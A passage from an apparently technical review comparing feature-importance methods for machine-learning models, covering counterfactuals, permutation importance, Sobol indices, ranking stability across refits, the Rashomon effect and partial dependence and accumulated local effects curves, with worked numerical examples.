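In the maps of single-pixel bounds, the standard model had some very sensitive pixels compared with the robust one. Gain generally gave non-zero importance to more pixels than the bounds did. This is expected because a pixel must appear in some split to change a decision, but it may appear in one and still be unable to change the decision for a particular image, like income in the two-tree example. Gain also gives one score per pixel for the whole model, while the bound differs from image to image.

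The comparison relies on visual inspection of a few digit images, without a rank correlation, and omits permutation importance and all output-based scores. A fairer test would compute the bounds for many cases and report, for each feature, the share of decisions that a realistic change could flip. An analyst could then compare these shares with any other feature ranking, but would still have to choose units that make changes in different features comparable. For example, if one person's £1 million income widens the range used to scale the income column, a scaled change of 0.01 may be worth £10,000.

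### Counterfactual changes and permutation importance

A more direct comparison comes from research on counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual is the smallest change to a case that would alter the decision, such as a change that would get a rejected applicant approved. In *Don't Explain Noise*, Forel, Parmentier and Vidal (2022) computed counterfactuals for random forests of 100 trees, each at most four splits deep. Their method finds the exact closest counterfactual, measuring distance by the weighted sum of the absolute changes. It also excludes changes people can't make, such as getting younger.

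The experiment used eight data sets. In each of 40 rounds, the researchers set aside five cases, fitted a forest to the rest and found a counterfactual for each of the five. The last column below gives the share of counterfactuals that still worked on a second forest fitted to the same data.

| Data set | Cases | Features | Still valid on second forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 45,222 | 11 | 62% |
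| COMPAS (reoffending) | 5,278 | 5 | 92% |
| Credit card default | 29,623 | 14 | 27% |
| German credit | 1,000 | 9 | 35% |
| Online news | 39,644 | 47 | 32% |
| Phishing | 11,055 | 30 | 80% |
| Spambase (junk email) | 4,601 | 57 | 17% |
| Student performance | 395 | 30 | 39% |

Forel and colleagues averaged the absolute change to each feature and compared the result with permutation importance. They report that the two measures were "very similar on all data sets". Limits on what people can change explained some of the main differences. For example, age group in the COMPAS data could only increase.

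Here, the features with high permutation importance were also the ones that changed most when a decision flipped. This counts against a sharp divide between accuracy-based and output-based scores, because counterfactuals, like output-based scores, don't use the true outcomes. If lost accuracy were a poor guide to what moves the output, we wouldn't expect the same features to stand out in both.

A formula from Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, helps to explain when the two should agree. Let $A$ be a classifier's accuracy, $\tilde{A}$ its accuracy after a perturbation that leaves the true classes alone, and $A^*$ the share of decisions that the perturbation leaves unchanged. Rearranged slightly, the formula is

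$$A - \tilde{A} = (2A-1)(1-A^*).$$

A classifier with 90% accuracy loses 0.8 percentage points of accuracy for every percentage point of decisions that change. For a given model with accuracy $A$, the factor $2A-1$ is the same for every feature, so if it is positive, both scores rank the features in the same order.

Liu states the formula for data and models in which all classes are equally common, but even with two classes it also requires the perturbation to flip right and wrong decisions at the same rate. In the earlier lending example, scrambling income flipped 90 right decisions and 10 wrong ones, and accuracy fell by 8 points, as the formula predicts for a model with 90% accuracy. Scrambling postcode flipped 100 right decisions and 100 wrong ones, so accuracy did not change, although the formula predicts a fall of 16 points. The formula will often overstate the loss of accuracy because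 perturbations tend to flip borderline decisions, where mistakes are also common.

There are also reasons to be cautious about the agreement that Forel and colleagues found. They show it in plots, without a correlation coefficient. Shallow trees can memorise only a limited amount of noise, and theory predicts that the scores differ most when a model has memorised noise.

The average counterfactual change is also an incomplete measure of what moves the output. In the earlier linear model $2X_1 + X_2 + 1.5X_3$, with a spurious weight on $X_3$, suppose that the size of a change is the sum of the absolute changes in the features. The smallest change that flips any decision is then to $X_1$ alone, so $X_1$ gets 100% of the average change. Permutation importance gives the three features 80%, 20% and 0%, while output variance gives them 55%, 14% and 31%. The counterfactuals would appear to confirm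 permutation importance, because both give $X_3$ 0%. If people couldn't change $X_1$, however, every counterfactual would change $X_3$ instead.

### When "robustness" means performance at every threshold

Pelegrina and Siraj (2022), in *Shapley value-based approaches to explain the robustness of classifiers in machine learning*, use "robustness" to mean the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is not the sense at issue here. A classifier that outputs probabilities needs a threshold above which it labels a case positive, and the ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as that threshold moves. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

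To divide the AUC among the features, they retrain the model on every possible subset $S$ of features, use the payoff

$$v(S) = AUC_S - 0.5,$$

and apply the Shapley rule. In one example, a naive Bayes classifier had to recognise forged banknotes from four measurements of 1,372 images. Its AUC was 94.0%. Of the 44.0 points above guessing, a measurement called variance earned 31.1, skewness about 12.2, kurtosis 0.6 and entropy 0.2. Dropping the two weakest features raised the AUC to 95.2%, while dropping variance cut it to 74.0%.

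These performance-based scores are useful for choosing features, but calculating them moves the threshold and leaves the inputs unchanged. Suppose one banknote checker relies on a single sensor and another averages ten, and both separate genuine notes from forgeries perfectly, so both have an AUC of 1. If one sensor fails in each, the first checker is useless and the second may be barely affected. Similarly, the digit models of Chen and colleagues had identical accuracy on clean data but a 24-fold difference in the change they could withstand.

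One of Pelegrina and Siraj's tests shows that a feature's share of the AUC can change without a change in its influence on the output. When they added an exact copy of the variance feature to the data, the two columns were each credited with 16.9 points, a little over half of what the original had received alone. But naive Bayes adds a separate term to the log-odds for each feature, and the copy doesn't change the original's term. A given fault in the original column therefore shifts the log-odds exactly as much as before.

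### Sobol indices for regions of an image

Output-based scores have had a more demanding trial in image recognition, where the features are pixels or patches of a picture. Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, adapted the total Sobol index to explain a single prediction:

1. Divide the picture into an 11 by 11 grid of 121 regions.
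2. Draw random masks that give each region a number between 0 and 1. At 1 the region stays as it is, at 0 it turns into a uniform colour, and in between it fades.
3. Run the network on the masked pictures and record its score for the class in question.
4. Estimate each region's total index with the Jansen estimator, from pairs of masks that differ only in that region.

With 32 masks in each of two starting sets, this takes 3,936 runs per picture. The variance comes from masking one picture, so the indices describe the model's prediction for that picture, not its behaviour over a population. In a picture of a lynx, comparing the total and first-order indices showed that the tips of the ears mattered only if an eye was also visible.

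To check the explanations, the researchers used a deletion test, which greys out pixels in order of importance and tracks the network's score for the class. A good ranking should make the score drop quickly, so a lower average is better. The next table gives results for 2,000 photographs and four networks. RISE is a rival method that uses random on-off masks, and occlusion hides one region at a time.

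| Ranking of pixels | ResNet50V2 | VGG16 | EfficientNet | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.235 | 0.168 | 0.124 | 0.137 |
| Occlusion | 0.350 | 0.357 | 0.252 | 0.357 |
| RISE | 0.127 | 0.121 | 0.119 | 0.114 |
| Total Sobol index | 0.121 | 0.109 | 0.104 | 0.107 |

The Sobol ranking beat RISE on every network with about half as many runs. Occlusion did much worse than a random ranking, which is odd. Missing the interactions between regions could make a ranking uninformative, but an uninformative ranking should do about as well as a random one. One possible reason is that random deletion scatters grey dots over the whole picture, which may disrupt a network's output sooner than a few solid patches do. If so, the test measures the pattern of the deleted pixels as well as their importance.

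With text, the result reversed, and occlusion did better than the Sobol method. On 1,000 sentences from film reviews, deleting words in the order given by occlusion lowered the score of BERT, a language model, to 0.531, compared with 0.662 for the Sobol ranking. The Sobol method's random masks had removed half the words on average, often including the ones that supported the decision. When Fel and colleagues removed far fewer words at a time, their method lowered the score to 0.527. The word ranking therefore depended on the assumed distribution of the inputs, as Sobol indices do in general.

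Deletion tests compare an output-based score with change in output, so they can't show whether the score also predicts lost accuracy. They resemble some real faults, such as dirt on a lens or an object blocking the view, but are less informative about slight noise in every pixel.

### Importance as the smallest damaging change

Greying out or blackening pixels has a built-in bias. Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, point out that replacing pixels with black hardly alters those that are already dark. A method tuned to such a test may therefore overlook a black dog. Their alternative is to look for small changes that do damage. For a set of features $S$, they define

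$$\epsilon^*_S = \min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta) \neq f(x), \quad \delta_j = 0 \text{ for } j \notin S.$$

This is the size of the smallest change to the features in $S$ that flips the decision when all other features are held fixed. If a ranking is good, a small change to its top features should be enough to flip the decision, while flipping it by changing only the remaining features should take a large change. Hsieh and colleagues measure both sizes for the top feature, the top two and so on, and summarise each series by the area under its curve.

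In the linear model with the spurious weight, suppose a case scores 3 points above the threshold. Changing one feature alone can flip the decision if $X_1$ moves by 1.5, $X_3$ by 2 or $X_2$ by 3. $X_3$ therefore ranks second, as it does by output variance, even though its permutation importance is zero. If $X_1$ and $X_3$ can both change, a combined straight-line distance of 1.2 is enough.

Finding the smallest damaging change to a deep network's input is usually intractable. Hsieh and colleagues search for damaging changes and use the smallest one they find as an upper bound on the true minimum. Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis*, object that a failed search does not prove that no damaging change exists, and that one explanation could require more than 50,000 searches. Their method, EVA, calculates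 guaranteed bounds on the network's outputs for all changes up to a chosen size, and uses them to derive an upper bound on how far any wrong class's score could exceed the predicted class's. It then recalculates this upper bound with one region of the image held fixed. The region's importance is the amount by which the upper bound falls.

A ceiling of zero or less proves that no change of the chosen size can flip the decision. The importance score has no such guarantee, because it is the difference between two ceilings and either may be too high. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) proves that, once EVA has selected enough pixels, its selection achieves the smallest possible damaging change, provided that this change is unique. EVA and the test used to judge it are both based on damaging changes, and the proof does not show how permutation importance would do on the same test.

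*Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) raises the further objection that altered inputs may lie outside the range of data the model was built for. It proposes tests that gradually change the model or the data instead, so that the tested cases stay realistic. This precaution is sensible for explaining ordinary predictions, but a test of resistance to manipulation must also include unusual inputs.

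### Useful features that are easy to disturb

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) argued influentially that a model's weak points can be useful features as well as useless ones with spurious weight, such as $X_3$. The paper uses "feature" to mean any pattern that a network extracts from a picture, rather than a single input. A pattern is useful if it helps to predict the class, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst small change to the picture. Non-robust features are patterns that are useful but not robustly useful.

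The researchers altered pictures slightly to mislead a network, then labelled each one as the object the alteration was meant to make the network see, instead of the object actually shown. They trained five kinds of network on these pictures. The better a kind of network did on test data, the more often alterations designed for the original network also misled networks of that kind trained on unaltered pictures. This fits the idea that separately trained networks learn the same brittle patterns from the data.

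*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) later narrowed the claim by testing the patterns across learning paradigms, meaning different ways of training a network. Robust patterns remained useful in all of them, but non-robust ones lost most of their value outside the paradigm that had produced them. Misleading alterations also hardly transferred between paradigms. Non-robust patterns therefore seem to be useful mainly within a particular paradigm.

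The distinction also applies to tabular data. Suppose a model correctly gives a weight of 10 to a feature with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a weight of 1 to a feature with a standard deviation of 1. If the features are independent, each adds 1 to the output variance and has a permutation importance of 2, so they score equally on both usual measures. But an error of 0.1 in the first feature changes the output by 1, while the same error in the second changes it by only 0.1.

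### Recent experiments with noise

The most direct test would be to add realistic noise to one feature of a trained model at a time, record the loss of accuracy and the change in output, and see whether permutation importance, SHAP importance or the total Sobol index best predicts the order of the features by each effect. A search in October 2026 found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that does this, though three papers come close.

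*Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics* (2025) added columns of pure noise to biological data, refitted neural networks and tracked both their test performance and their SHAP rankings. The rankings drifted further from the original as the number of noise columns grew. In one comparison, one group of networks had steadier rankings but lost test performance, while the other group's performance stayed near-perfect. With a different base layer size, the second group had the steadier rankings. A steady SHAP ranking was therefore no sign that a model's test performance would hold up as noise was added. But the experiment added useless features and didn't disturb the existing ones.

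*Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) fitted decision trees to artificial data with known rules. In one dataset, the outcome was "yes" when exactly one of two features was "yes". Noise lowered the importance scores of both features under every method tested, including SHAP. The study again checked the scores against the known rule, not against the harm done to the model.

Sengupta, Khadka and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability of Complex AI Models with Correlation Impact Ratio*, propose a score that they describe as stable under noise. For a feature with mean $\bar{x}$, an output with mean $\bar{y}$, and $m$ halfway between the two means, the basic version is

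$$\frac{n\left[(\bar{x}-m)^2 + (\bar{y}-m)^2\right]}{\sum_i (x_i-m)^2 + \sum_i (y_i-m)^2}.$$

This formula does not depend on how the feature's values are paired with the outputs, so shuffling the column, as permutation importance does, leaves the score unchanged. A feature with the same mean as the output scores zero even if the model copies that feature as its output. A score like this can be very stable under noise without showing which inputs the model relies on.

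## Repeated fitting: how stable the rankings are

How much an importance ranking changes between runs depends on what the analyst repeats, because each kind of repetition captures only some sources of random variation.

| Source of variation | What to repeat | What to keep fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | Shuffle the column again | Model and test cases |
| Test sample | Score the model on new or resampled test cases | Model |
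| Training seed | Refit with a new random seed | Training and test cases |
| Training sample | Refit on new or resampled training cases | Type of model and test cases |
| Type of model | Fit another kind of model | Training and test cases |
| Case being explained | Alter the case slightly and explain it again | Model |

For the permutation importance of one feature in one type of model, the first four sources add up. If the analyst averages $B$ independent shuffles, the variance of the score is

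$$V = V_{train} + V_{seed} + V_{test} + \frac{V_{shuffle}}{B}.$$

Each term is the variance that its source adds, averaged over the sources before it. Only the last term contains $B$, because every shuffle uses the same model and test cases.

Suppose the four variances are 7, 6, 3 and 4, with the last due to shuffling. With one shuffle the total is 20, with ten it is 16.4 and with 100 it is 16.04. An error bar from the 100 shuffles would be $\sqrt{4/100} = 0.2$, while the standard deviation over complete repetitions is 4.0, twenty times as large. Dorador's single fixed rearrangement has the same limitation, since it removes only the shuffling variance.

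The standard deviations in scikit-learn's diabetes example also measure only the variation from shuffling. They are small enough that shuffling noise is unlikely to have put s5 ahead of body mass index, but a refitted model might still rank the two differently.

### Measures of agreement

The usual measure for whole rankings is Spearman's rank correlation. For $p$ features without ties,

$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{p(p^2-1)},$$

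where $d_j$ is the difference between feature $j$'s two ranks. Swapping two neighbouring features lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8 if there are four features, but only to 0.998 if there are twenty. Values from data sets of different widths are therefore hard to compare.

Other measures compare only the top of each list. The Jaccard similarity divides the number of features that two top-$k$ lists share by the number that appear in either. Average overlap also takes order into account. It computes the share of features that the two lists have in common in their top $d$ positions, for each $d$ from 1 to $k$, and averages these shares.

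Jaccard similarity and average overlap can differ on which of two lists is closer to the original. If the original top three is income, age and postcode, a list with income and age swapped has a Jaccard similarity of 1 and an average overlap of 0.67. A list that replaces postcode with debt has a lower Jaccard similarity, 0.5, but a higher average overlap, 0.89. An analyst who wants to know which three inputs to guard would prefer Jaccard similarity, while average overlap would suit one who can guard only a single input.

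### Repeating the split

Sirocchi and Verda (2025), in *Enhancing interpretability of rule-based classifiers through feature graphs*, compared four importance scores for decision trees on 15 public data sets. One was their own, calculated from a graph of features that appear together in a tree's rules. They used five-fold cross-validation, which holds out each fifth of the data in turn. To test usefulness, they retrained trees on the top five features by each score and measured accuracy. To test stability, they averaged the Spearman correlations between the rankings from different folds. The averages below are calculated from their published figures.

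| Score | Average accuracy, top five features | Data sets with best accuracy | Average rank correlation | Data sets with most stable ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 78.7% | 8 | 0.42 | 1 |
| Default tree score (Gini) | 78.2% | 1 | 0.56 | 4 |
| SHAP importance | 78.1% | 0 | 0.55 | 2 |
| Feature graph | 78.5% | 7 | 0.56 | 8 |

Permutation importance was therefore among the best scores for choosing features but clearly the least stable. However, accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on average, so all four rankings were about equally useful for choosing features.

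The low stability has two likely causes. First, any two training sets in five-fold cross-validation share three quarters of their cases, while the held-out sets share none. If Sirocchi and Verda computed permutation importance on the held-out cases, as is usual, the data behind it varied more between folds than the data behind a score computed on training cases. Second, the Spearman correlation covers the whole list, including features that hardly help the model. Their permutation importances are around zero, so their order depends on chance.

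A ranking may be unstable because the features matter equally, as in the Balance Scale data set. The outcome is which way a scale tips, and the four features are the weight and its distance from the centre on each side. By symmetry, all four matter equally, so there is no correct order. The rank correlations were between 0.05 and 0.11 for all four scores.

In a larger study, *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025) split each data set at random 100 times, refitted the models and compared the resulting rankings by average overlap and other measures. They tested 14 methods, including permutation importance, SHAP values, the coefficients of linear models and several scores designed for neural networks. The rankings were often unstable. They varied more than the predictions did, and more in classification than in regression. No method was always the most stable.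 On a set of DNA sequencing data, permutation importance with a random forest had an average overlap above 0.9, while every other method scored below 0.3. The reverse happened in most of Sirocchi and Verda's data sets, so neither result supports a general verdict on permutation importance.

Gan and colleagues also looked for a link between accuracy and stability. Within a data set, more accurate methods did not in general have more stable rankings. Only two data sets showed a significant relationship, and one of these was a genetic data set on which neural networks had both low accuracy and unstable rankings. A given method's rankings were also not significantly more stable on the data sets where it predicted better. They conclude in the abstract that there is "no association", but this claim is stronger than the evidence supports, because results varied so much between data sets that a moderate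 association could have gone unnoticed. The finding still counts against using high accuracy as a reason to trust a ranking.

Each new split changes the training cases and the test cases together, so neither study can tell how much of the instability each causes.

### Changing the type of model

Electrospinning uses an electric field to draw a polymer solution into very thin fibres. Mahdian, Ender and Pardy (2026), in *Cross-Model Consistency of Feature Importance in Electrospinning*, fitted 21 models to the same 96 experiments to predict fibre diameter from four settings, and ranked the settings in each model by SHAP importance. All 21 models ranked solution concentration first. The rank correlation between pairs of models averaged 0.584, and each pair shared an average of 77.8% of their top three settings.

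Both figures are what chance would produce once concentration is ranked first, although they look like moderate agreement. If every model put concentration first and ordered the other three settings at random, the expected rank correlation would be 0.6. Two top-three lists would be identical a third of the time and otherwise share two settings, for an expected overlap of 0.778.

The published means and standard deviations of the ranks are enough to work out how often each setting took each place:

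| Setting | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration | 21 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flow rate | 0 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Voltage | 0 | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| Distance to collector | 0 | 2 | 15 | 4 |

Mahdian and colleagues call distance moderately stable because its rank varied less, but the counts suggest more simply that flow rate and voltage usually ranked second and fourth, in either order, with distance third. Ranks do not show whether these disagreements were large, because a model in which the three settings have almost the same SHAP importance can get the same ranks as one in which they differ tenfold.

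The 21 models also differed in accuracy. Ensembles of trees explained close to 90% of the variance in diameter, while linear models did moderately well and neural networks did worse. Some of the disagreement may come from models that had not learned the relationship. Still, an engineer who fitted only one model could easily have concluded that flow rate was the second most important setting or the least important, depending on which one they chose.

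### Ten repetitions with a very large sample

Rankings can be very stable when data are plentiful. *AICO* (Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn, 2026) proposes a performance-based score that doesn't require shuffling. For each test case, the method replaces the feature with a reference value, such as its average in the training data, and records how much the loss rises. For a yes-or-no feature, the reference is the opposite value. The score is the median rise over the test cases, and a sign test checks whether the loss rises in more than half of them. The confidence intervals treat the fitted model as fixed, so they cover variation in the test sample but not in training.

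The whole procedure was repeated ten times on simulated data, with a million training cases and half a million test cases each time. Twelve of the 19 features affected the outcome, and the neural networks explained over 99% of its variance. AICO gave ten of the twelve features the same rank in every trial. The other two, features 4 and 5, swapped between ninth and tenth place. They enter the outcome only through the term $2x_4x_5$, so they are exactly tied, and more data could not settle their order. Permutation importance was just as stable, with the same two features swapping.

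AICO and permutation importance nevertheless disagreed about feature 9 in every trial. AICO ranked it first, permutation importance ranked it seventh, and the seven other measures in the comparison ranked it sixth or seventh. Feature 9 is a yes-or-no feature with a weight of 5, so flipping it always moves the expected outcome by 5, which typically raises the squared error by about 25. Feature 12 also has a weight of 5, but it is continuous and many of its values lie near the average, so the median rise is only 12.9. Permutation importance shuffles the values, which changes feature 9 in only half the cases and gives full weight to the extreme values of feature 12. For a perfect model, the permutation importance is 12.5 for feature 9 and about 83 for feature 12. Repeating the experiment can't show which ranking is better. An analyst who expects a field to flip in every record would prefer AICO's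 ranking, and one who expects records to get mixed up would prefer the ranking from permutation importance.

### The Rashomon effect and model class reliance

*Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "Rashomon effect" for models that perform similarly but give conflicting explanations of the same data. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which witnesses contradict one another about the same incident. For example, the credit models of Sen and colleagues made nearly the same predictions whether they used income, age or both.

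When features are correlated, models with nearly the same error and predictions can give a feature very different importance. Suppose that $Y = X_1 + X_2 + \varepsilon$, where the noise has variance 1 and the two features have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The best model gives both features a weight of 1 and has a mean squared error of 1. Changing the weights to $1+t$ and $1-t$ changes the predictions by $t(X_1 - X_2)$. The two features are nearly equal in most cases, so the error rises by only $0.2t^2$. With $t = 0.5$ or $t = -0.5$, the error is 1.05, and the predictions of these two models have a correlation of 0.97. The permutation importance of $X_1$ is 4.35 in the first model and 0.55 in the second. An output-based score, the average squared change in the prediction when $X_1$ is permuted, is 4.5 in the first and 0.5 in the second.

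Fisher and colleagues therefore report a range. Their measure, model class reliance, is the smallest and largest model reliance (the ratio of the errors after and before scrambling) among all models of a given class whose error is close to the best:

$$\left[\min_{f} \frac{e_{perm}(f)}{e_{orig}(f)},\ \max_{f} \frac{e_{perm}(f)}{e_{orig}(f)}\right] \quad \text{over all } f \text{ with } e_{orig}(f) \le e_{best} + \epsilon.$$

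For linear models in this example and $\epsilon = 0.05$, the range for $X_1$ is 1.52 to 5.14. If the features were independent, it would be only 2.48 to 3.33. Every good model in the class relies on the feature for its accuracy if the lower end is well above 1, and none does if the upper end is close to 1.

The disagreement between such models reflects a real difference in robustness. If the sensor for $X_1$ adds independent noise of variance 1, the squared error rises by 2.25 in the first model and by 0.25 in the second. A lender still choosing a model can use the range of scores to look for one that depends less on an unreliable input, but a lender already using a model needs only that model's score.

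### Averaging models or averaging scores

One response to the Rashomon effect is to fit many models and average their importance scores. Paillard and colleagues argue for averaging the models' predictions instead and computing importance once, for the combined model. The two methods can give different results because most importance scores are not linear in the model.

For a linear model with independent features, permutation importance is $2\beta c$, where $\beta$ is the feature's true weight and $c$ is the model's. This score is proportional to $c$, so averaging the scores of several models gives the same result as scoring their averaged model. The contribution to output variance is $c^2$, so the two results can differ. If a feature has no real effect and two models give it weights of 1.5 and −1.5, its average contribution is 2.25, but the averaged model gives it a weight of zero and so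 a contribution of zero.

Paillard and colleagues mainly study Leave-One-Covariate-Out (LOCO), which compares a model with one refitted without the feature. Each of the two models has some excess error over the best possible predictor, and the difference between their excess errors distorts the score. Averaging the scores leaves this distortion in place, whereas averaging the models shrinks it. For $B$ models whose outputs have a pairwise correlation of $\rho$, they derive

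$$\text{error of the averaged model's score} \approx \left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{B}\right) \times \text{error of the averaged scores}.$$

With ten models and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 0.55. With a correlation of 0.9 it is 0.91, and adding models can't bring it below 0.9. The formula leaves out the random error from a finite test sample and assumes that refitting without the feature doesn't change the models' systematic bias.

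The simulations used three standard test functions with 20 features. Scoring the averaged model gave more accurate LOCO and SAGE values, and the rankings agreed better between folds. The gain was larger when the models differed in their training samples than when they differed only in their seeds, which suggests the training sample was the greater source of error in these experiments. The seed mattered more for neural networks than for forests.

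Averaging the models hardly improved permutation importance, although they predicted much better. The method compares the same model's error before and after shuffling a feature, so most of the model's excess error cancels.

A medical example used blood proteins to predict body mass index in 46,382 people. The average of ten models explained 62% of the variance, compared with 54% for a typical single model. LOCO scores from the averaged model picked out two proteins with a known link to insulin, but when the single models' LOCO scores were averaged instead, the scores for these proteins were hard to distinguish from zero. This is weaker evidence than the simulations because the true importances are unknown.

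The advice suits a scientist who wants to learn about the process behind the data. For an auditor, the right choice depends on which model is in use. If an organisation runs the averaged model, spurious weights that cancel in the average don't affect its output, so a score that ignores them is correct. If it runs one of the ten individual models, the averaged model's score would not show the weak points of the model in use.

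### RAMPART's search for the top features

Averaging scores or models uses the same effort on every feature. Chen, Tang and Allen (2025), in *Top-k Feature Importance Ranking*, propose a method called RAMPART that concentrates on the features likely to be at the top. It works with any importance score:

1. Draw a small random subset of the cases and of the features, called a minipatch.
2. Fit a model to it, compute the importance scores and rank the features in it.
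3. Repeat for many minipatches and average each feature's ranks.
4. Keep the better half of the features and discard the rest.
5. Start again with the remaining features, until the pool is close to the number wanted.

RAMPART takes six rounds to find the top 10 of 1,000 features, and the last round compares only 31. Those 31 features appear together in many more minipatches than they would if all 1,000 were still being compared, so their average ranks are more precise.

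Chen, Tang and Allen prove that the method finds the correct order with high probability if three conditions hold on average over minipatches. The main condition is that the more important of two features ranks higher more than half the time. They also require that no two of the top features are tied. The proven advantage over the same procedure without discarding is modest. With six rounds and a similar number of minipatches, discarding lowers the upper bound on the failure rate from 6% to 4%. They report larger gains in simulations.

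The assumption about ties excludes cases like Balance Scale, though RAMPART would still return an order for them. Its ranking also describes many small models, each missing most of the features. If a minipatch contains only one of two correlated features, that feature gets credit for both. The ranking can help a geneticist choose which genes to test in a laboratory, but it does not measure how a particular model would respond to a faulty input.

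### Small changes to the case being explained

Explanations of single predictions can also change when the case changes slightly. Suppose a model's output is the larger of two scores, $f = \max(x_1, x_2)$. For a case with scores of 1.01 and 1.00, the slope of the output is 1 in the first score and 0 in the second. If measurement noise changes the scores to 1.00 and 1.01, the output is still 1.01, but the slopes swap. An explanation based on slopes would then attribute the output entirely to the second score instead of the first.

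SHAP values are less fragile here. If the scores are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, the two SHAP values differ by less than 0.01 in either case. Their order still flips, but their sizes show that the features are practically tied. A test that adds small amounts of noise to a case should therefore compare the sizes of the importance values as well as their order. A fragile explanation does not imply a fragile prediction, since in this example an error of 0.01 cannot change the model's output by more than 0.01.

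### Stable rankings and robust models

A stable ranking can still be useless. For example, a score that ranked features alphabetically would give the same ranking in every fit. Gan and colleagues claim only that stability is necessary for trusting an interpretation. Even that claim needs a qualification, because a ranking can be unstable when the underlying scores are stable.

Suppose two features have average scores of 10 and 9.9, and each score varies independently between fits with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the variation is normal, the features swap places in 44% of fits. With average scores of 10 and 7 and the same variation, they swap in only about one fit in 90,000 because the gap is larger. Reporting each score with its spread over refits lets readers see which differences are real. Some researchers also leave near-ties unranked.

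A more robust model can even have a less stable ranking. Of the two banknote checkers described earlier, the one that averages ten sensors is less vulnerable to a fault in any one of them. But if the ten sensors have equal weights, their importance scores are tied, and two fits will agree on the top sensor only about one time in ten. In the checker that relies on a single sensor, that sensor will rank first every time.

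## Effect curves and signed scores: which way a feature moves the output

The usual importance scores don't show the direction of a feature's effect. This hardly matters for random noise, which pushes a feature both ways, but a person who gains from a high output will push a feature only in the direction that raises the output. Suppose a lender's score rises by 10 points for each year in the current job and falls by 10 points for each outstanding loan. If the two features are equally spread out, they contribute the same variance to the score. If the lender takes the number of loans from a credit register, an applicant can easily increase that number by borrowing more, but this only lowers the score, whereas overstating the years in the job raises it.

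The worst-change measure for manipulation therefore needs one budget for raising a feature and another for lowering it. If a person can lower feature $j$ by at most $a_j$ and raise it by at most $b_j$, the largest gain is

$$W_j^+(x) = \max_{-a_j \le t \le b_j} \big[f(x+te_j) - f(x)\big].$$

*Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) uses separate costs for raising and lowering a feature when training a model, because lowering some features makes an attack less useful to the attacker.

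On the engineering blog of Nubank, a digital bank, Felipe Almeida gives similar advice for credit and fraud models. He writes that a team needs to know which features have the most predictive power, which ones users can exploit, and how particular values move the output. Whether users can exploit a feature depends on where its values come from, so the team may have to ask its software engineers. He recommends plots of signed SHAP values and partial dependence to show how values move the output. In his example, a simple model's estimate of heart disease risk rises steeply from about age 54. If an insurer gave benefits to high-risk people and let them report their own age, some would learn by trial and error to claim to be over 54.

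This is one company's advice, and Almeida does not report testing whether it reduces successful attacks. His first piece of advice could also mislead a team that measures predictive power by permutation importance, which misses spurious weights that people can exploit.

### Partial dependence and individual curves

A partial dependence curve shows the model's average prediction as a function of one feature:

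$$PD_j(x) = E[f(x, X_{-j})].$$

To draw the curve for income, an analyst enters £20,000 as the income of every case in the table, leaves the other features unchanged, runs the model and averages the predictions. She then repeats this with £30,000, £40,000 and so on.

The curve shows how the model's output changes with a feature, which can differ from how the real outcome changes. The earlier model $2X_1 + X_2 + 1.5X_3$ has a spurious weight of 1.5 on $X_3$, so the curve for $X_3$ has a slope of 1.5. That slope correctly predicts how the output changes if somebody falsifies $X_3$, but it is wrong for somebody who hopes to improve the real outcome by actually changing $X_3$.

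If features are correlated, the average includes impossible cases, and the model has to extrapolate. Averaging the predictions only over real cases with an income near £20,000, then near £30,000, and so on, avoids this, but the resulting curve includes the effects of other features. Suppose the model is $f = X_1$, and $X_1$ and $X_2$ both have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The average prediction for real cases then rises by 0.9 for each unit of $X_2$, even though the model doesn't use $X_2$. The partial dependence curve for $X_2$ is flat, which correctly shows that an applicant would gain nothing by overstating $X_2$.

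Individual conditional expectation curves (individual curves) use the same predictions as partial dependence without averaging them. Each curve shows what the model would predict for one case at every value of the feature. The largest gain $W_j^+(x)$ is the curve's highest point within the person's budget, minus its height at the person's real value. Correlation affects these curves too, but each one passes through a real case and is most reliable near it. An analyst studying natural variation can ignore the distant parts of a curve, but an analyst studying fraud can't, because the model in use will return a prediction for a false value however implausible it is.

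### Accumulated local effects

Accumulated local effects, or ALE, avoid most impossible cases by moving each case only a short way. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, describe the calculation:

1. Divide the feature's range into intervals that each contain about the same number of cases.
2. For each case in an interval, run the model with the feature at the upper edge and at the lower edge, and record the difference.
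3. Average the differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from left to right, and shift the resulting curve so that its mean is zero.

For a smooth model, the curve before the final shift is

$$g_j(x) = \int_{x_{min}}^{x} E\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\,\Big|\, X_j = z\right] dz.$$

The average at each value covers only cases that have about that value, so the other features stay realistic. Unlike an average of real predictions, the method measures only the change caused by moving feature $j$. If the feature doesn't interact with any other, the curve recovers its effect in the model exactly, apart from a constant, however correlated the features are. For example, if $f = X_1$, the curve for $X_2$ is flat even when $X_1$ and $X_2$ are correlated.

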